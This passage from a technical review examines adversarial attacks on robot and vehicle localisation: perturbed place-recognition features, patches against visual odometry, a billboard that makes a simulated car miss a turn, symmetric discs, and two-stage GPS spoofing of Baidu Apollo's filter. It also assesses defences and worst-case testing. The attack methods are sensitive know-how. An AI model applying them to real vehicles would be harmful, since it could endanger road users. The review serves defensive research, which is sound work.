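$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\tau\, f \cdot c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, f \cdot c_j)} .$$

A large $\tau$ puts nearly all the probability on the best entry. The adversary can now follow the gradient to lower the probability of the correct entry, or to move the whole distribution away from the original one. The printed formula for the second aim would bring the distributions closer together, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign. The adversary must fully know the network and the codebooks, and the method alters both the pixels and the features inside the software.

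On Pittsburgh250k, a collection of street images, a ResNet18 network with 32-bit codes found a correct image first in 85.2% of cases. Li and Shang's results table shows that the attack reduced this to 47.1%, while ordinary PGD reduced it to 59.6%. Their text gives 36.9% for the attack, but the table lists that figure for 16-bit codes, which started at 81.7%. Longer codes held up better, with 54.8% at 64 bits.

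When Li and Shang injected the change into the features of eleven other place-recognition methods, success rates on a smaller Pittsburgh collection fell by 9 to 21 percentage points. A²GC, which Li and Shang also developed, had the smallest drop.

The experiments also included outdoor runs with a ground robot and a drone. The robots matched ten images a second against 500 stored ones, and the attack intervened once a second. Localisation errors increased on all six routes. The attack ran fast enough for a moving robot, but it ran on the robot's own computer, so the test does not show that anyone could carry it out from the roadside.

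Neither study reports a geometric check after retrieval, like the one ORB-SLAM applies to loop closures. If the adversary has altered only the vector, the camera image is intact and shows a different place from the one retrieved, so the check should nearly always reject the match. It may pass if the two places look alike, as the two junctions in the SLAMTricker tests do. Rejecting the match prevents a false position but does not give a vehicle that has lost its pose the correct one.

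### A patch that mimics motion

Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked TartanVO, a visual odometry network, with a patch that does not move or change. A feature-based system would have little trouble with most static patches, because their features are fixed points on a wall and give correct matches. This is why Zhang and Mori had to use moving content against feature-based odometry. A network relies on a learned statistical link between image patterns and motion, and a static pattern can exploit errors in that link.

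The researchers had full access to TartanVO and used PGD to find the patch that pushed the accumulated path furthest from the truth. In each frame, the software projected the patch $P$ onto the wall and kept its brightness between that of a black surface, $I_0$, and a white one, $I_1$:

$$I_P = H(P)\,(I_1 - I_0) + I_0 ,$$

where $H$ is the change in perspective. The simulated patch was 30 metres square and hung on a building in a virtual city. The table gives the average deviation as a share of the distance travelled.

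| Test | Patch's share of the image | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, a patch for each path | 22% | 26% | 103% |
| Simulation, one patch for all paths | 22% | 26% | 80% |
| Simulation, paths not used in the design | 22% | 26% | 61% |
| The same, smaller patch | 10% | 26% | 48% |
| The same, smallest patch | 7.5% | 26% | 31% |
| Indoor drone, a patch for each path | 9% | 15% | 34% |
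| Indoor drone, paths not used in the design | 9% | 15% | 19% |

The controls make this evidence stronger than that from the GCN-SLAM study. Random patches and shuffled versions of the adversarial patch both slightly reduced the error, so the adversarial patch's effect comes from the arrangement of its pattern, not from its colours or contrast. The test on unseen paths is less demanding than it sounds, because only the starting positions changed, not the scene or the patch's location.

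TartanVO also received the true distance travelled between frames, on the assumption that a vehicle can estimate it from its speed. The attack could therefore falsify only the direction of travel and the rotation. For a straight path of the correct length, a deviation of 103% corresponds to a heading error of about 62 degrees, compared with 15 degrees for the usual 26%. A gyroscope would detect an error of that size.

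Nemcovsky and colleagues inserted the patch digitally into recordings of real drone flights. Each flight covered about 1.5 metres towards a screen that was 7.2 metres away at the start, where four printed markers showed where the patch would go. The researchers used these markers to estimate how bright a printed patch would look before inserting it into the frames. On unseen paths, the error grew from about 23 to 30 centimetres.

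In one simulation, the network's output steered the drone over a distance of 45 metres. The drone deviated by 71% of that distance with the patch and by about 63%, or 28 metres, without it. Because the navigation failed even without the patch, this test provides little evidence of how the attack would affect a working vehicle.

### A billboard and a missed turn

The most direct localisation network takes one image and outputs the vehicle's coordinates. In *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks*, Brand, Naeh and Teitelman (2022) trained such a network on 90,000 images from a virtual city of about 1.4 by 1.1 kilometres. They then designed a billboard that would make a car miss a right turn.

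They did not use gradients because the software that could calculate them for such a large scene needed more than their hardware could provide. Their algorithm changed a few of the billboard's 256 coloured squares, checked the network's output on images along the street and kept the change if the output had moved the right way. It favoured moderate shifts in the output across many images over large shifts in a few. The attack therefore requires a great many of the network's outputs, but no other access to the network.

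The attack aimed to make the car seem further back than it was. In simulation, the car's estimated position began to lag about 60 metres before the junction, eventually by up to 33 metres. When the car passed the last point at which it could safely turn, the navigation software still placed it short of the zone where it should start preparing to turn. Black, white and random billboards did not cause this failure.

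A shift of 33 metres is only slightly larger than the network's average error of 30.4 metres on test images. The attack still worked because the errors it caused all pointed the same way. The navigation software fitted a straight line through the last eight predictions, which reduces independent random errors by about a third but does not reduce a constant shift.

A geometric check on the network's output would have caught the error easily, but there was none. Suppose a sign in the map is 50 metres ahead of the vehicle and 5 metres to the side. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it appears 100 pixels from the image centre. From the estimated pose, 33 metres further back, it should appear 60 pixels from the centre, so the reprojection error is 40 pixels. To make this comparison, the vehicle must also detect the sign and have its mapped position, which the network was supposed to make unnecessary.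 Wheel sensors would also help, because they would measure about 33 metres more travel over the last stretch than the pose estimates implied.

### Symmetric backgrounds

Newer models take several images at once and output the camera poses or a 3D point for every pixel. In *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models with printed discs, each made of twelve identical slices. If a camera moves 30 degrees around a disc, each slice takes its neighbour's place and the disc looks unchanged, so the background makes the camera appear not to have moved.

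The first version used slices of ordinary desktop texture. For the second, the researchers used the gradient of one model, DUSt3R, to find a slice that made it estimate the same orientation from every viewpoint. They placed 24 objects on the discs and photographed them with five cameras from 20 to 50 centimetres away. The table shows the share of camera pairs whose relative rotation the model estimated to within 15 degrees.

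| Model | Ordinary desktop | Symmetric desktop texture | Optimised disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| MASt3R | 99% | 45% | 6% |
| Ray Diffusion | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| Ray Regression | 79% | 27% | 10% |
| RelPose++ | 57% | 30% | 20% |
| PoseDiffusion | 64% | 19% | 14% |

Of these studies, only this one tested its attack with a real object in front of a real camera. The attack also transferred well, although the researchers had used only DUSt3R to design it. This is probably because the disc is symmetric, which makes it ambiguous to any method that relies on the background, whereas Malone and colleagues' pixel changes exploited the weights of one network. In a simulated comparison, unoptimised symmetric desktop texture reduced the share of correct rotations to 46%, while an optimised asymmetric image left it at 59%.

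Ding and colleagues do not report applying a robust geometric check to the models' output. DUSt3R merges its results for all image pairs into one reconstruction, but this did not help because the pairs gave the same false answer. A check based on majority agreement could fail for the same reason if most matches lie on the disc. The object in the middle and the room behind it would give correct matches, but perhaps too few.

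### From these tests to a road vehicle

The seven sets of experiments differ in what they let the adversary change.

| Study | What the adversary changes | Access to the network | Geometric check afterwards | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gkeka and colleagues | Pixels | None | Yes | Indoor recordings |
| Malone and colleagues, eight attacks | Feature vector in the software | Write access to the vector | None reported | Recorded robot routes |
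| Malone and colleagues, FGSM | Pixels | Full for one network, none for three | None reported | Recorded road images |
| Li and Shang | Pixels and features in the software | Full | None reported | Street images; robot and drone |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues | Patch inserted into images | Full | None | Simulated city; recorded drone flights |
| Brand and colleagues | Billboard in a simulated scene | Outputs only | None, only smoothing | Simulated city |
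| Ding and colleagues | Printed disc | Full for one model, none for five | None reported | Tabletop |

None of these studies put a physical object in front of a moving road vehicle. The attacks inside the software show that the networks are fragile, but an adversary with that much access could overwrite the pose directly. The two simulated patches are closer to a roadside attack, though both targeted networks far too inaccurate for a car that must be located to within 10 centimetres. Both patches also had to be large. The one in the odometry study was 30 metres, about as tall as a ten-storey building, and it lost most of its effect when it filled only 7.5% of the image. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 60 metres before a junction in just over four seconds, so a billboard there would have little time to affect its position estimate.

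The kaleidoscopic disc has no close counterpart on a road, because a car does not circle a small object. The nearest equivalent would be a pattern that repeats along the direction of travel, such as a fence with evenly spaced posts, which looks the same after the car advances by one gap. Chen and colleagues exploited this ambiguity with their repeated texture, and it affects both learned and hand-designed features.

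The most plausible learned system for a car combines learned features with a conventional back end. Only the GCN-SLAM study tested such a hybrid, and its adversary had no access to the feature network's gradient. An adversary with that gradient could try to create false matches that all agree on one pose, which a geometric check cannot reject, but none of these studies attempted this.

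## Defences around the pose estimator, 2019 to 2026

If planted features fit the same false pose and outweigh the genuine ones, their residuals are small and a robust estimator cannot detect them. Researchers have therefore built defences outside the estimator. These use information that the matches do not contain, such as the texture around each feature, a separate record of the vehicle's motion, or readings from other sensors.

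### Abnormal texture

Ikram and colleagues proposed a database of attack images as a defence against their own loop-closure attack. According to Malone and colleagues, a robot with this database could reject loop closures caused by similar images. An adversary could evade this defence by using a new picture.

Chen and colleagues, whose posters misled SLAM systems on a BMW, tried something more general. The texture inside their posters is denser than the texture around them. The software first measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, relative to its own brightness:

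$$\xi = \arctan\Big(\sum_i \frac{x_i - x_c}{x_c}\Big).$$

Here $x_c$ is the brightness of the pixel and $x_i$ is the brightness of neighbour $i$. Dividing by $x_c$ keeps the score the same in bright and dim light. A pixel of brightness 100 with eight neighbours of 110 scores 0.67, while a dark dot of brightness 50 among neighbours of 200 scores 1.53, close to the maximum of 1.57.

The resulting texture image then passes through a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. The network rebuilds textures similar to its training data well and others badly, so a large difference between input and output marks a region as abnormal.

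After an alarm, the back end switches to a Cauchy loss with a threshold $k_j$ for each feature $j$ based on that feature's reliability. An unreliable feature gets a small $k_j$, so its influence on the estimate starts to fall at a smaller residual.

In the earlier example of a car at a red light, 60 features on a lorry had moved 4 pixels while 40 genuine ones had stayed still. With $k$ at 0.5 pixels for the lorry's features and 5 pixels for the genuine ones, the estimate moves by only 0.1 pixels. Correct reliability values can therefore protect the estimate even when most features are false. Swapping the two values moves the estimate by 3.96 pixels. Chen and colleagues define reliability so that it rises with the density of the surrounding features, which would favour their own posters. But they also write that the method strengthens features from sparser regions, so the definition is probably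 a mistake.

They tested the alarm in 38 scenarios with an attack and 62 without, including scenes with ordinary billboards and pedestrians. It caught 36 of the 38 attacks and raised no false alarms. The paper's text describes this as catching all 36, but its table also lists two misses. With only 62 attack-free scenarios, the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 5%, which would be a nuisance in daily driving.

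The best evidence that the defence reduces position errors comes from public recordings, because the same recordings were used with and without the attack. The table gives selected results as RMSE.

| Recording | System | No attack | Attack | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, city | DynaSLAM | 3.25 m | 23.20 m | 3.07 m |
| KITTI, city | ORB-SLAM3 | 3.37 m | 14.50 m | 4.15 m |
| KITTI, city | pl-SVO | 17.62 m | 23.21 m | 19.15 m |
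| 4Seasons, countryside | ORB-SLAM2 | 5.27 m | 26.03 m | 5.25 m |
| Complex Urban | ORB-SLAM3 | 9.30 m | 31.05 m | 12.89 m |
| RobotCar, city | ORB-SLAM2 | 12.77 m | Lost track | 15.00 m |

The defence worked less well on the indoor robot. In the corridor, it reduced ORB-SLAM3's error under attack from 7.64 to 4.77 metres, still about three times the 1.52 metres measured in earlier runs without an attack. For SVO Pro, it reduced the error only from 9.16 to 8.60 metres.

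Chen and colleagues concede that an adversary could generate patches that look more like legitimate textures. They suggest that the defence could keep learning from new attacks, but did not test this. An attacker could also evade the defence more simply by avoiding unusual texture. The white van in the SLAMTricker tests blocked genuine features with a plain surface, and an ordinary moving lorry can shift features without any patch. The texture search also concentrates on likely places such as roadsides and buildings, so it may miss other vehicles.

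### Images that contradict the reported motion

A different check tests whether the images fit the vehicle's reported motion, regardless of their appearance. *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (Xu, Deng and Zhang, ICRA 2025) presents such a detector. The detector triangulates features from the last few keyframes into a small temporary map. It uses the reported motion to predict where each map point should appear in the next image, and pairs each prediction with the nearest detected feature. It then adjusts the pose to minimise the reprojection errors, and raises an alarm if the mean error is still above 40.

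A second rule covers a false position, such as one from a spoofed satellite signal. It raises an alarm if the reported position jumps while the reprojection error stays normal. (The printed formula has the inequality for the jump the wrong way round and would raise an alarm for small changes.)

In a simulated city, the detector caught 99.5% of attacks within 100 milliseconds in fog-free weather. This figure includes attacks that hide or relabel obstacles, which the detector finds with similar checks inside the outlines of detected objects. In one localisation test, a false sideways offset raised the error to 132, more than three times the threshold. The detector caught nothing in fog because feature extraction failed. At motorway speed, it raised false alarms because fewer map points stayed in view long enough to be reliable. Xu and colleagues do not say how often these false alarms occurred.

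The localisation attacks in these tests put false poses directly into the driving software's data channel and left the camera images intact, so the images could reveal that the poses were false. With planted features, the images themselves are misleading, and a pose computed from them agrees with them. The detector can then help only if the reported motion comes from another source, such as wheel sensors.

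Even with wheel sensors, the detector would probably miss the lorry at the red light. The wheel sensors register no movement, so the detector predicts that every feature will stay where it was. After the pose adjustment, the residuals are the 1.6 and 2.4 pixels calculated earlier, an average of 1.9 over all 100 features. This is far below the threshold of 40, and so is the average squared error of 3.8, if the threshold applies to squared errors instead. The adjustment removes much of the evidence because it fits the camera pose to the images before the software measures the error. Checking whether the adjustment is larger than the wheel and inertial measurements allow would be more sensitive.

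Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to manipulate most of the keypoints, which are spread across the image. This is difficult in a busy street, but less so if the attacker waits until only a handful of features are usable, as in SLAMTricker.

### What a vehicle does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond to it, and a false alarm can make the vehicle lose a good position estimate. Malone and colleagues studied how accurate a detector must be for its benefits to outweigh this loss. They simulated detectors rather than building one. The simulated detectors raised alarms at random, with chosen probabilities, on recordings of an office and a university campus.

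Their robot drove through zones, each with a "safe" speed, either fast or slow, that the robot did not know. At the safe speed, the adversary attacked 10% of the images, and at the other speed 70%. Each attack overwrote between 10% and 50% of the image's feature vector. The robot ignored any position estimate that set off the alarm. After ten alarms, it tried each speed for ten images and continued at the one with fewer alarms. (Speed stands in for anything the robot could change, such as its route or its choice of sensor.)

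The table shows the mean position error on the campus. The detectors in the last four columns had false alarm rates of 50%, 40%, 25% and 5%, respectively.

| Network | No detector | Catches 50% | Catches 60% | Catches 75% | Catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-GeM | 1.03 m | 1.01 m | 0.73 m | 0.49 m | 0.35 m |
| NetVLAD | 1.44 m | 1.41 m | 1.01 m | 0.57 m | 0.35 m |
| SALAD | 0.65 m | 0.67 m | 0.52 m | 0.38 m | 0.29 m |

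A detector that caught only 75% of attacks still roughly halved the mean error, because its alarms help the robot identify the safe speed. It raises an alarm for 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60% of the images at the wrong speed, but for only 30% at the safe speed. With ten images at each speed, the robot can identify the safe one about nine times in ten. A detector that catches 50% raises an alarm for half the images at either speed, so the robot can't use it to tell which speed is safe.

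Detectors hardly reduced the largest error, which matters more than the mean for a road vehicle, because a single missed attack can produce it. With SALAD on the campus, the largest error was 80.8 metres without a detector and 78.6 metres with the best one.

Malone and colleagues also counted a robot as lost if the adversary attacked more than half of its images. Between 75% and 95% of runs succeeded without a detector. All runs succeeded with every detector, including the one that carries no information, so the improvement cannot come from detection alone. Frequent changes of speed probably helped by preventing long stretches at the wrong speed.

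The required accuracy also depends on how common attacks are. In the simulation, the adversary attacked about 40% of the images when there was no detector. On an ordinary road nearly every image is genuine, and at ten images a second a false alarm rate of 25% means two or three false alarms every second. The simulated misses were also independent, but a real adversary who finds a patch that the detector misses can use it every time, and the detection rate for that patch is close to zero.

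### How a filter weighs several sensors

The sensors of a self-driving car provide a more independent check than the camera's own images. Most systems combine them with a Kalman filter. For a single quantity, such as the sideways position, let $x$ be the prediction with variance $P$, and $z$ a reading with variance $R$. The filter computes

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z-x), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)P .$$

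The gain $K$ is close to 1 when the filter is uncertain and the reading claims to be accurate, and close to 0 in the opposite case. Before it applies a reading, the filter usually runs an outlier test. In the common Mahalanobis test described earlier, it rejects a single reading if

$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R} > 3.841,$$

which means that the gap exceeds 1.96 standard deviations.

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres and an attacked satellite receiver reports a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The test rejects any reading more than about 11 centimetres from the prediction, and the gain is 0.26, so the adversary can shift the estimate by at most 3 centimetres. The next few lidar readings correct most of that error.

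If the lidar has had little to match for a while and the standard deviation of the prediction has grown to 30 centimetres, the satellite reading can be almost 60 centimetres off and still pass the outlier test. The gain is 0.97, so the estimate moves by 58 centimetres. Its standard deviation also falls to 5 centimetres, because the satellite reading is reported as accurate. If the next lidar reading is correct and has a reported accuracy of 20 centimetres, the test meant to protect the estimate rejects it, because it is 58 centimetres away and the limit is now 40.

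### The take-over effect

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this effect in the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system. The software combines satellite positioning, lidar and inertial sensors, without using the camera, and has a reported accuracy of 5.4 centimetres.

On an artificial drive without sensor noise, the most damaging ten-second sequence of false satellite positions found in a search moved the position estimate by less than 8 centimetres. On a real recording of about four minutes, most attacks also failed, but the error exceeded 2 metres in 14% of the ten-second windows. In those windows the error grew exponentially, and the filter eventually rejected the lidar readings as outliers. Statistical tests linked the effect mainly to high initial uncertainty in the filter and high uncertainty in the lidar matching.

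An attacker cannot see these uncertainties from outside, so Shen and colleagues designed a two-stage attack by a following car. The attacker first sends a small constant offset until the victim visibly drifts in its lane, a sign that the filter is uncertain, and then increases the offset. On the Apollo recording, the two stages together succeeded in 98% of cases, while either one alone succeeded in at most 14%.

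On six recorded drives, a two-minute attack moved the estimate far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of cases, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These rates use the best attack settings for each drive. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings on other drives, as a real attacker would have to, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%. But five of the drives had no lidar map, so the researchers gave the filter the true position in place of lidar output, which made the attack harder. They also tested the attack on the full Apollo software in a driving simulator, though not on a real car. The simulated car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other.

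Zhang, Cheng and colleagues reported in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) that satellite spoofing succeeds faster and more often during acceleration and high-speed cruising. They tested this on their own simulated filter and on two existing systems, one of them Apollo's. Shen and colleagues had found no significant link between inertial measurements and take-over, but they analysed only one short drive on local roads. In their artificial drive, stronger acceleration did increase the error.

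### From satellites to cameras

These success rates do not apply to attacks that plant visual features. A satellite spoofer can follow a car for two minutes, adjusting the false position in small steps and watching the response, and the average successful attack took about 30 seconds. A poster is in view for only a few seconds, and the attacker cannot adjust it in that time. A screen on a lorry driving ahead of the victim would be closer to satellite spoofing, because it could stay in view longer and change its image.

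The weakness, however, is in the filter, not the satellite signal. The filter assesses each reading by its reported accuracy and its distance from the current estimate. Planted features that agree with one another leave small residuals, so a camera pose computed from them may be reported as highly accurate. If that pose arrives while the other sensors are uncertain, it could take over the estimate as a false satellite reading can. No study discussed here has tested this on a car.

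Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, studied a filter on small drones whose camera data were under attack. Each drone found its position relative to a ground robot of known size. A neural network drew a box around the robot in the image, and the software calculated the distance from the box's width. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a robot half a metre wide fills 100 pixels at 5 metres. If an attack widens the box to 110 pixels, the calculated distance falls to 4.5 metres.

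An attack can also make the network miss the robot. The filter then skips the position update and continues with velocities from visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with inertial data. Because odometry drifts, the error grows until the next good detection. The model treats the odometry as always available, although it uses the same camera as the object detector. This is reasonable if the attack affects only the detector, but planted visual features could also corrupt the odometry, which would give the filter two false inputs.

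Shen and colleagues recommend the camera as a defence against satellite spoofing, since it should detect the car crossing lane markings when it drifts out of its lane. They note that the car sometimes leaves its lane on purpose, markings wear away, and physical attacks can also deceive lane detection. Even perfect detection of spoofing would leave the car without a reliable position, so it might have to stop in a motorway lane because it could not safely find the hard shoulder.

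### Bounding the risk of an undetected fault

Aviation uses a more formal method, called integrity monitoring, to decide when a position is safe to use. It estimates the probability of hazardous misleading information (HMI), meaning a position error that exceeds a set alert limit without triggering an alarm. In *Recursive Integrity Monitoring for Mobile Robot Localization Safety* (2019), Duenas Arana, Abdul Hafez and colleagues extended the method to a robot that matches lidar measurements to mapped landmarks.

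The calculation goes through hypotheses $H_h$ about which matches are false, and adds up the risk from each:

$$P(\text{HMI}) = \sum_h P(\text{HMI} \mid H_h)\,P(H_h) .$$

For each hypothesis, the software looks for the worst combination of false values. Larger measurement errors shift the pose further but are more likely to trigger the alarm, so the worst combination maximises the probability that the pose error exceeds the limit multiplied by the probability that the alarm is not triggered. To decide whether to trigger the alarm, the software squares the differences between predicted and actual measurements, scales them by their expected variance and adds them up over the last few time steps. It represents earlier faults as a position error of the worst possible size.

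The eight-feature example from the discussion of breakdown points shows how the two factors in the sum work against each other. Three features, each with 5 centimetres of noise, fix the vehicle's sideways position. The example assumes an ordinary least squares estimator and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. Duenas Arana and colleagues put the usual chance of a false match at about 1 in 1,000 per landmark and treat the matches as independent. The table shows what it takes to shift the position by 10 centimetres.

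| False features | Error needed in each | Chance that no alarm sounds | Chance of this many by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 cm | 10% | 3 in 1,000 |
| Two | 15 cm | 86% | 3 in 1 million |
| Three | 10 cm | 99.9% | 1 in 1 billion |

When false features arise by accident, cases with a single false feature account for almost all the risk, about 3 in 10,000. Three false features that agree with each other are nearly impossible to detect, but they add only one in a billion to the total risk.

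In a simulation with an alert limit of 1 metre, the risk peaked where the robot passed between two groups of landmarks and the geometry was poor. In a test with tree trunks as landmarks, reducing the lidar's range from 25 to 20 metres raised the risk considerably because the robot saw fewer trees.

### Fault probabilities and adversaries

The last column of the table is meaningless when there is an adversary. If one poster carries all three sideways features, either all three are false or none are. The relevant probability is then the chance that somebody has put up such a poster, which experiments with accidental mismatches cannot measure.

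The same assumption determines which faults the monitor checks. To limit computation, Duenas Arana and colleagues leave out hypotheses with many simultaneous faults and add a small allowance for their probability. With 20 matches and a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, the allowance for five or more faults is about 3 in 100 billion. If one vehicle in a million passes a poster with five planted features, that allowance is too small by a factor of nearly 40,000.

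The search for the worst combination of false values remains useful because it makes no assumption about why they are false, so it applies to deliberate attacks as well as accidents. A monitor for hostile conditions could treat all features on one object as a single fault, then report how many objects an adversary would need to cause a dangerous error without triggering an alarm. This number is similar to a breakdown point, except that the attack must also go undetected. It would identify stretches of road where one billboard is enough to cause such an error and the vehicle needs a position source that does not depend on the camera. The calculation would still rely on a correct map, and it would not cover planted features that have become map points.

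## How robustness is tested: from random errors to worst-case attacks

Most tests of robust estimators use random errors. Researchers take a problem with a known answer, replace a share of the correct matches with random wrong ones, and raise that share until the estimator fails. In one test, Antonante and colleagues aligned a model aeroplane from 200 matches and repeated the trial about 20 times at each outlier rate. The limits of up to 90% outliers mentioned earlier come from such tests. *ROBIN* (2020), a filter that removes outliers before graduated non-convexity (GNC) runs, claims to raise the limit to more than 95% after tests on four problems, including camera pose.

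These percentages depend on the outliers being random, because false matches that agree can outvote the correct ones. Suppose that a share $r$ of the matches is wrong at random, a share $a$ is planted so as to agree on one false pose, and the rest is correct. The false pose has more support than the true one when

$$a > 1 - r - a, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a > \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

Without accidental mismatches, the adversary needs just over 50% of the matches. If 60% of the matches are accidental mismatches, the adversary needs just over 20%, and if 80% are, just over 10%. The usual test sets the adversary's share $a$ to zero and varies only the accidental share $r$, so it never comes near these thresholds.

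More trials would not help. If 80 of 100 matches are wrong at random, and the image size and tolerance are those of the earlier RANSAC example, the chance that some false pose has 21 supporting matches, one more than the true pose, is below 1 in 10⁵⁰.

Random outliers are also easier to handle than the accidental mismatches that occur in normal operation. If the front end searches only within 15 pixels of a landmark's predicted position, as the ORB-SLAM family does, every mismatch falls inside that circle. A mismatch then has about a 1 in 25 chance of falling within 3 pixels of where a nearby false pose would place the landmark, compared with 1 in 33,000 if it could fall anywhere in the image.

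Random tests are still useful for measuring running time and revealing sensitivity to tuning. On a simulated map, Antonante and colleagues ran an older method, dynamic covariance scaling, at several settings. At one setting it withstood 90% outliers, but at a setting ten times larger its error grew steadily with the outlier rate. On a real dataset, it began to fail at 50% outliers.

### Injecting faults into a vehicle localiser

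A second kind of test disturbs a complete localisation system. Albrecht and colleagues recorded eight bus drives of 39 to 140 metres and injected nine faults one at a time, each at three severities. Five faults changed the sensor data before the front end processed it, and the other four changed the list of detected landmarks before the back end matched it to the map. The baseline system used only lidar to detect landmarks.

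The table gives averages over the eight drives, calculated from the published values, with the undisturbed run as 1.

| Fault | What the value counts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or offset in the odometry | Detections | 0.98 |
| Lower lidar frequency | Detections | 0.33 |
| Lidar turned by 1 to 10 degrees | Detections | 1.36 |
| False landmarks added | Matches | 0.81 |
| 40% to 80% of landmarks removed at random | Matches | 0.84 |
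| Landmarks shifted by 1 to 10 metres | Matches | 0.68 |
| Landmarks beyond 10 to 30 metres removed | Matches | 0.47 |

Albrecht and colleagues conclude from the first row that the system handles odometry errors well. But the detectors use only the lidar scan, so they should find the same landmarks regardless of odometry errors, and the number of detections does not measure how those errors affected the pose.

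The third row has a similar problem. In three drives, rotating the lidar roughly doubled the detection value, although a miscalibrated sensor can hardly have improved the localisation. These values raise the overall robustness score, a weighted sum of detection, matching and position terms. The score was 0.83 on suburban roads and only 0.70 on a test track with optimal conditions. If the three doubled values were counted as 1, the detection term for the suburban roads would fall from 0.95 to 0.85, about the same as on the track.

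The method is sound because it shows which part of a system reacts to which fault. To simulate an adversary, the tester would choose the faults that do the most harm. The shifted landmarks come closest to an attack because they all move together, but the test counts matches without checking whether they are correct.

### Comparing losses on faulty satellite data

Zhang tested six M-estimators, each at four levels of efficiency, on satellite measurements from a drive through Aachen. About 22% of the measurements in the city's dataset came from satellites without a direct line of sight. The table shows the mean horizontal error over the whole route in metres for five of the losses. (Welsch is another name for the correntropy loss in Yang and Huang's filters.)

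| Loss | 95% efficiency | 90% | 85% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | 2.09 | 1.91 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Cauchy | 1.38 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Geman-McClure | 0.99 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Welsch | 3.75 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 70.38 |
| Tukey | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Zhang recommends Cauchy and Geman-McClure, and the table supports choosing either over Huber. It does not support his claim that every loss becomes more robust as its efficiency falls, because Geman-McClure did best at 95% efficiency. Tukey's results barely change with the tuning in any part of the drive, and Welsch's results at 85% are nearly identical to Tukey's. Some of these numbers may be copying errors.

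The ranking also depends on the efficiency setting. In the stretch with the heaviest signal blockage, Geman-McClure had a smaller error than Cauchy at 95% efficiency (0.67 versus 2.12 metres) but a larger one at 90% (1.80 versus 0.76 metres). The faults were accidental and their number depended on the streets, so the test does not show how the loss functions would rank as an adversary gains control of more measurements.

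### The largest error a lidar scan allows

A worst-case test specifies what the adversary may change, then calculates or searches for the largest resulting error. The clearest examples use lidar.

Laconte, Lisus and Barfoot (2023), in *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Localization Under Adversarial Corruption*, studied the iterative closest point algorithm (ICP). ICP pairs each point in a scan with the nearest point in the map, moves the scan to reduce the distances, and repeats. If the pairs are fixed and the rotation is small, each step is a linear least-squares problem, so each coordinate of the estimated pose is a weighted sum of the measurements. Let $h_i$ be the change in the estimated sideways position per unit change in measurement $i$.

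The software rejects any measurement whose residual exceeds a cut-off $d$. An adversary therefore does best to push each corrupted residual to $+d$ or $-d$, whichever moves the estimate in the desired direction. If $w_i$ is the ordinary noise in the clean measurements, the largest error is

$$|e|_{\max} = \Big|\sum_{i\ \text{clean}} h_i w_i\Big| + d\sum_{i\ \text{corrupted}} |h_i| .$$

The first term is random and the second is fixed, so one can calculate the probability that the error exceeds a given limit. Laconte and colleagues call a place resilient to corruption of a given share of the scan if the error has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 20 centimetres. To avoid trying every combination of points, they divide the scan into 30 sectors and corrupt whole sectors.

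With a cut-off of 30 centimetres, localisation on a suburban route in Toronto withstood corruption of about 15% of the scan on average. This fell to about 12% on a main street with few structures nearby, and lower still at a large crossroads. If every point measured sideways position equally well, causing an error of 20 centimetres would require corrupting two-thirds of the points, since $0.3 \times 2/3 = 0.2$. The real figure is much lower, mainly because a few structures provide most of the information about sideways position.

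In one underground map, the worst corruption bent a wall in a way that prevented ICP from rotating its alignment and forced a pure sideways shift. If the whole wall had moved in one direction, ICP would have accounted for part of the change with a rotation.

The formula leaves out ICP's repeated pairing of points, so Laconte and colleagues compared it with the full ICP algorithm on 250 map sections, with a quarter of each scan corrupted. The formula predicted a larger error than ICP produced in more than 98% of cases. In the rest, its prediction was too low by a few centimetres or milliradians. The formula is therefore a good estimate of the worst case, but not a proven bound.

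### The same calculation for a camera

A camera version replaces distances with pixels. Suppose a camera sees ten points near the image centre, five at 20 metres and five at 50 metres, and the software estimates a sideways shift and a turn. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of one metre moves the near points by $a = 50$ pixels and the far ones by 20. Least squares then gives each point the weight

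$$h_i = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2},$$

where $\bar a = 35$ is the average. The weights are $\pm 15/2250$, or $\pm 0.0067$ metres per pixel. With a cut-off of 3 pixels, each corrupted feature can add 2 centimetres to the error. An adversary needs five of the ten to reach the 10-centimetre tolerance.

If the far points are at 25 metres instead of 50, the weights triple. Each corrupted feature then adds 6 centimetres of error, so two are enough. In both scenes, the adversary has to push near and far features in opposite directions, because pushing two near and two far features the same way would change only the estimated turn.

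A realistic camera version of the lidar analysis should corrupt all the features on one object together, because a poster or lorry can carry many of them. It should also allow new features, whereas the lidar formula allows only altered ones. The weights come from derivatives of the projection, so the software must recalculate them as the pose changes. The lidar analysis also assumes a good starting pose in every frame. Laconte and colleagues warn that a series of slightly wrong poses could carry the estimate further from the true pose, and a camera system that starts each frame from the previous estimate has the same weakness.

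### Searching for the worst case

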